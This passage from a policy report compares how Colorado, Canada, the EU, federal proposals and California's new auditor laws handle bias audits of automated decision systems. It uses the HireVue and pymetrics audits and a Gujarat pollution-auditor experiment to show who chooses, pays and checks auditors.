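Deployers will have duties from January 1, but unless a court order changes, the attorney general could not enforce them. The *Minute Order* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado on April 27 with the consent of both sides, bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the 2026 session. It covers every violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. If the state adopted the rules in mid-December, xAI could file in mid-January and the court might take months to decide. The act also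 gives consumers no new right to sue.

The rules were still in draft at a public hearing on October 26. At the hearing, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months to comply. Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general had only informally promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC complained that the draft would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

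### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government relies on self-assessment, but only for its own systems. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for departments, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and required compliance from April 2020. Before a department starts using a covered system, it must complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results.

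Some questions measure risk, such as how reversible the decision is and whom it affects. Their points add up to a raw score, which the tool expresses as a percentage of the maximum. Other questions award points for safeguards, such as consultation and data-quality checks. If a department earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points, the tool reduces its raw score by 15%. The final score sets the system's impact level:

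| Level | Score | Outside peer review | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person |

The peer reviewers may be academics, researchers from non-profits, specialists from another government body or hired contractors. A department must publish their review or a plain-language summary of it. Level IV systems also need the Treasury Board's approval.

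The department's own answers therefore determine how much outside scrutiny it gets. A system with a raw score of 55% starts at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. With enough safeguard points, the score falls to about 47%, which is Level II, and the system may decide alone. The safeguards may justify this, but the department earns points for having a process rather than for its results. For example, it earns points for having a documented way to test its data for bias, whatever the tests showed.

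There is little evidence on whether agencies complete the required assessments. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, and colleagues published the Tracking Automated Government register, which listed about 300 automated tools used across Canadian government. The federal government had published fewer than 20 assessments by then. Many of the tools did not need an assessment, because they predated the directive, belonged to other levels of government or made no decisions about individuals. As with New York's missing audits, outsiders cannot tell how many of the rest broke the rules.

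The published assessments give more information about risks and safeguards than New York's tables of ratios. But they are mostly a department's answers to set questions, without the test results behind them, so readers can rarely judge the assessments' quality. They also do not show whether the directive has made decisions fairer.

### The European Union's split

The EU's AI Act uses both independent assessment and self-assessment. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must undergo a "conformity assessment", a check against the act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most systems in sensitive areas, including hiring, credit scoring and education, the developer does this check itself, then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database.

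Two groups of systems may need a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has authorised to check products against EU law. The first is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Developers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise, including when no such standards exist, a notified body must do it. The second is AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. A notified body checks this AI if the existing rules for the product already require a notified body's check.

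According to the act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside checks "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers know product safety but have little practice with the risks of software that ranks job applicants or borrowers. The European Commission can later extend outside checks to hiring, credit and the other areas, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. The EU shared BSA's concern about missing standards and CalChamber's about missing auditors, but treated both as reasons to delay independent audits rather than rule them out for good.

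The rule for biometrics is harder to reconcile with that reasoning, because without a standard, a notified body has no more to work from than the developer does. The EU seems to have decided that when standards are missing and the stakes are high, someone other than the developer should make the judgment.

The EU has no results yet either. The duties for high-risk AI were supposed to begin in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring, credit and similar uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

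Public bodies, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, must do their own assessment of how the system affects people's fundamental rights before first using it. They must then notify a regulator of the results.

### Federal proposals and California's privacy rules

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill introduced several times since 2019, would require large companies to do their own assessments of automated systems used in important decisions and send summary reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Unlike Colorado's 2024 act and BSA's proposal, the bill would therefore give the regulator information from every covered company without an investigation.

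Under a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, federal agencies must test a "high-impact" system and complete an impact assessment before using it. The assessment must include an independent review, but the reviewer can work for the same agency if they did not help develop the system.

California's privacy regulations use "independent" in a similar way. They require some businesses to have independent cybersecurity audits, but an employee may do the audit if they are objective and do not report to the managers who run the security programme. For decisions about people, the regulations require only a risk assessment, which the business does itself. The business must certify to the state privacy agency that it has done the assessment and supply it in full on request.

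These assessments will also miss many systems. California's definition of automated decision-making covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business falls outside this definition if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's new act also covers tools that only assist a decision, if their effect on it is more than trivial.

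The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey first introduced in 2024, comes closest to a general federal mandate for independent audits. Under the bill, developers and deployers would have to hire an independent auditor to evaluate a system before release, and deployers would need another for yearly assessments of its effects. The full reports would go to the FTC and summaries to the public. But the firm would first make its own preliminary assessment, and would need the auditor only if it concluded that the system might plausibly cause harm.

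## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

A company that commissions an audit can usually influence which questions the auditor asks and how the public learns the results. HireVue and pymetrics both commissioned audits before New York City passed its law, and both audits drew criticism.

### HireVue's press release

In 2019 EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue, partly over its analysis of applicants' faces in recorded interviews. HireVue later hired ORCAA, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, to audit one use of the software, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. ORCAA asks whom a system might fail, then checks what the company does about each concern.

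HireVue announced the result in a January 2021 press release, quoting ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In the same release, HireVue said it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. Someone reading both statements could have thought that ORCAA had cleared the feature EPIC complained about.

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read ORCAA's audit of HireVue and objected in *Independent Auditors Are Struggling to Hold AI Companies Accountable* (2021). He wrote that ORCAA had examined neither facial analysis nor the predictions of employee performance that critics had attacked. Its report therefore could not show that HireVue's assessments in general were unbiased. HireVue also made readers accept restrictive terms before they could download the report.

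ORCAA usually defends a narrow scope by arguing that nobody can judge an algorithm apart from a particular use, because the same software can harm different people in different settings. That is a good reason to audit one use at a time, but a press release about the audit should still make clear which use the auditor examined.

### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics assessed job applicants with short computer games. An employer's successful staff played the same games, and the software identified applicants who played like them. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it against the four-fifths rule.

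Researchers at Northeastern University, who had access to the source code, checked whether the software did what the company claimed. For example, they checked whether the models used demographic data as an input and whether an employee could bypass the fairness test by mistake or on purpose. Their paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson et al., 2021), reports that the software largely passed.

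Pymetrics paid Northeastern University a little over $100,000 for the audit, according to Hilke Schellmann's 2021 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Young, Katell and Krafft criticised the conference that published the audit and pointed out that medicine has long considered it a serious conflict of interest when a company funds evaluations of its own products. To address the conflict, the Northeastern team disclosed the funding and secured a contractual right to publish whatever it found.

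That protects the audit's findings but not the choice of what to test. The team did not test whether the games predict who will do a job well. A tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample, even though it would be useless to the employer and arbitrary to the applicants it rejected.

Goodman and Trehu discuss the charge of audit-washing in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). The charge fits HireVue's publicity better than the Northeastern paper, in which the team stated what it had and had not examined. Neither case shows that payment changed a finding, because nobody knows what an unpaid auditor would have reported.

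### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose, pay and check auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire an outsider to audit their emissions every year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

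The experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator made three main changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the auditors' readings.

In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

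Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from better auditors.

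The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

All the auditors in the experiment were outsiders, so it can't show whether outsiders do better than a firm's own staff. It does show that outside auditors may not be independent in practice if the firm chooses and pays them. Because the researchers made all the changes at the same time, they could not fully separate the effect of random assignment from that of the pay or the repeat checks.

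AI bias audits may be harder to recheck than pollution audits. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney and compare the two readings. Someone who rechecks a bias audit can catch arithmetic errors or invented data, but cannot recover the sex or race of applicants who never stated it. Auditors may also disagree in good faith about which measure of fairness to use.

Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that could shut a factory down, whereas New York sets no pass mark for bias audits. Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can all do the same job, which is easier to find for measuring factory pollution than for auditing software.

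### Proposals to regulate auditors

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho looked at how other fields organise audits. They recommended an oversight board to accredit AI auditors, legal rights of access to the systems, and a national system for reporting harms so that auditors know where to look. They concluded that, without such institutions, requiring audits would be unlikely to make companies accountable.

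Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini made similar recommendations in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) after surveying 152 people in the field and interviewing 10 of its leaders. Besides compulsory independent audits, they wanted companies to disclose key findings so that other experts could review them, and to involve the people most likely to be harmed. They also wanted a formal way to evaluate auditors, possibly including accreditation.

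These remedies address different failures. Public reporting would have let anyone compare HireVue's press release with ORCAA's report. Access rights would help the New York auditors who asked vendors for records and were refused. But a firm could still replace a strict accredited auditor with a lenient one, unless someone else chose the auditor or rechecked the work. Limiting access to accredited auditors could also shut out the academics and journalists who have exposed some of the worst systems.

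In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic proposed a funding arrangement closer to Gujarat's common pool. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic's framework for regulating advanced AI suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. The proposal concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the same arrangement could pay for bias audits.

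### California's register of auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. The first, AB 1405, gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to open a public register. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

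The act therefore requires auditors to register, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, so a company that checks its own system apparently doesn't have to register. It is also unclear whether an auditor who only calculates impact ratios must register, since those ratios test outcomes rather than internal controls.

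Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have an interest in the client that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count. People working on an audit may not seek a job with the client until they have finished. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months before accepting such a job.

The auditor must give the client a report that notes any important gaps in evidence or access, so a vendor's refusal to supply records should appear in it. But the act does not require the client to publish the report or send it to the state, so HireVue could have issued the same press release under these rules.

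Auditors must list their qualifications and the standards they use, but the act does not require them to pass a test. The register must include a notice that a listing is not an endorsement. The agency may investigate reports of misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Complaints led to little in New York, even though audits there are supposed to be public. In California, the people most likely to report misconduct may be the auditors' own employees, whom the act protects from retaliation.

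Licensed accountants are exempt from the detailed rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's standards. Their own licensing board, which opposed the bill, would investigate them. The agency expects the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Anthropic, Common Sense Media and TechEquity Action supported AB 1405. BSA, CalChamber and three technology trade groups opposed it. BSA had complained in 2025 that AI auditing lacked "a robust framework for governing the professional conduct of AI auditors". When the legislature proposed such a framework, BSA objected that the bill risked settling on audits before lawmakers had identified the problem. These positions are consistent if BSA's real fear is that having regulated auditors available will make it easier to pass laws requiring audits. But an industry group can't indefinitely oppose audits because there are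 no rules for auditors while also opposing those rules.

### Voluntary verification

The second law, SB 813, lets the same agency designate auditors as "independent verification organisations" if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria. These organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fees cannot depend on the result. They must report each year on their methods and any changes in funding that affect their independence.

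The act does not require a developer or deployer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, also described the framework as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers and deployers still have one incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. That is weaker than the presumption of reasonable care in Colorado's repealed act.

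Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored SB 813, and Eticas, which sells algorithm audits, supported it. The June 2026 draft would have created a state commission to write standards for AI audits. The trade group TechNet opposed that draft, and CalChamber opposed it unless the legislature amended it. CalChamber argued that the commission's seven members could not have the expertise to write standards for every industry. The final act has no commission and instead requires the agency to consult working groups.

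Neither law adopts the main changes from the Gujarat experiment. Companies will still choose and pay their auditors, and no one will routinely repeat the auditors' work. A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result removes only the most obvious conflict of interest.

### The bill that would have required audits

California's AB 1018 would have guaranteed auditors customers by making audits compulsory. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists the Service Employees International Union's California branch and TechEquity Action as the bill's sponsors. CalMatters (2025) reported that the bill had more than 70 opponents when Bauer-Kahan postponed it in September 2025.

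After the bill returned, amendments in August 2026 removed both the third-party audits and the impact assessments, according to OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), a notice from a business council that still opposed the bill. The August 28 version, in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), kept notices, explanations and appeals, much like Colorado's replacement act. The Senate did not pass this version before the session ended, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the bill as dead.

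Neither law Newsom signed requires a California employer, lender or landlord to buy a bias audit. New York City's law still requires employers to have one for the hiring tools it covers.

Illinois has gone further, but for a different kind of AI. In July 2026 it enacted a law requiring yearly independent audits of major developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, StateScoop reported. As the legislature passed it, the bill gave auditors access to all the material they reasonably need and let the attorney general see their reports. Developers must also publish summaries. The audits check compliance with safety rules and don't test for bias, such as a hiring tool favouring men.

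### Who sells audits and certificates

The UK government has tried to increase the supply of auditors without requiring companies to use them. It counted 524 firms that sell AI "assurance", a broad term for auditing, testing and certification, but only 84 specialise in it. The total is a poor guide to how many could do a competent bias audit.

In September 2025 the UK's technology department published its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*. The department planned to bring professional bodies and companies together to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills auditors need, as a step towards certifying individual auditors. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The client chooses and pays the auditor under the roadmap, as under California's laws.

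New York City's experience suggests that requiring audits can also create a supply of auditors. According to a 2025 committee analysis in CalMatters' record of AB 1405, many AI auditing firms exist largely because of the city's mandate. The analysis names Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI. This growth in supply doesn't show that the new firms audit well.

Large accounting firms are entering the market too, and they follow established rules. Under the international standard ISAE 3000 and its US counterparts, an accountant examines a subject against stated criteria and gives either "reasonable" or the weaker "limited" assurance. The rules cover independence, evidence and the wording of the conclusion, but they do not define fairness. If a vendor states that it tests every model against the four-fifths rule, an accountant can confirm this without judging whether the rule is the right test.

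Firms that sell audits have a commercial interest in more of them. The legislature's analyses of AB 1405 cite a KPMG survey in which 80% of business leaders expected third-party review to become an integral part of ethical AI use. KPMG sells such reviews, and judging by its title, the cited publication is about AI in financial reporting, not hiring or lending.

Many certification bodies sell certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. A certificate shows that a company has a process for handling risks such as bias, but not how any particular tool treats applicants. A certified vendor could therefore sell a screening tool that gives women an impact ratio of 0.6.

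The client pays for the certificate, and the certifier hopes the client will renew it. A-LIGN, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, supported AB 1405. A compliance company stands to gain when the law recognises its trade, though A-LIGN's support is not evidence against the register. Unlike the EU's notified bodies, these certifiers have no legal power to keep a product off the market, so a vendor that fails can still sell its software without the certificate.
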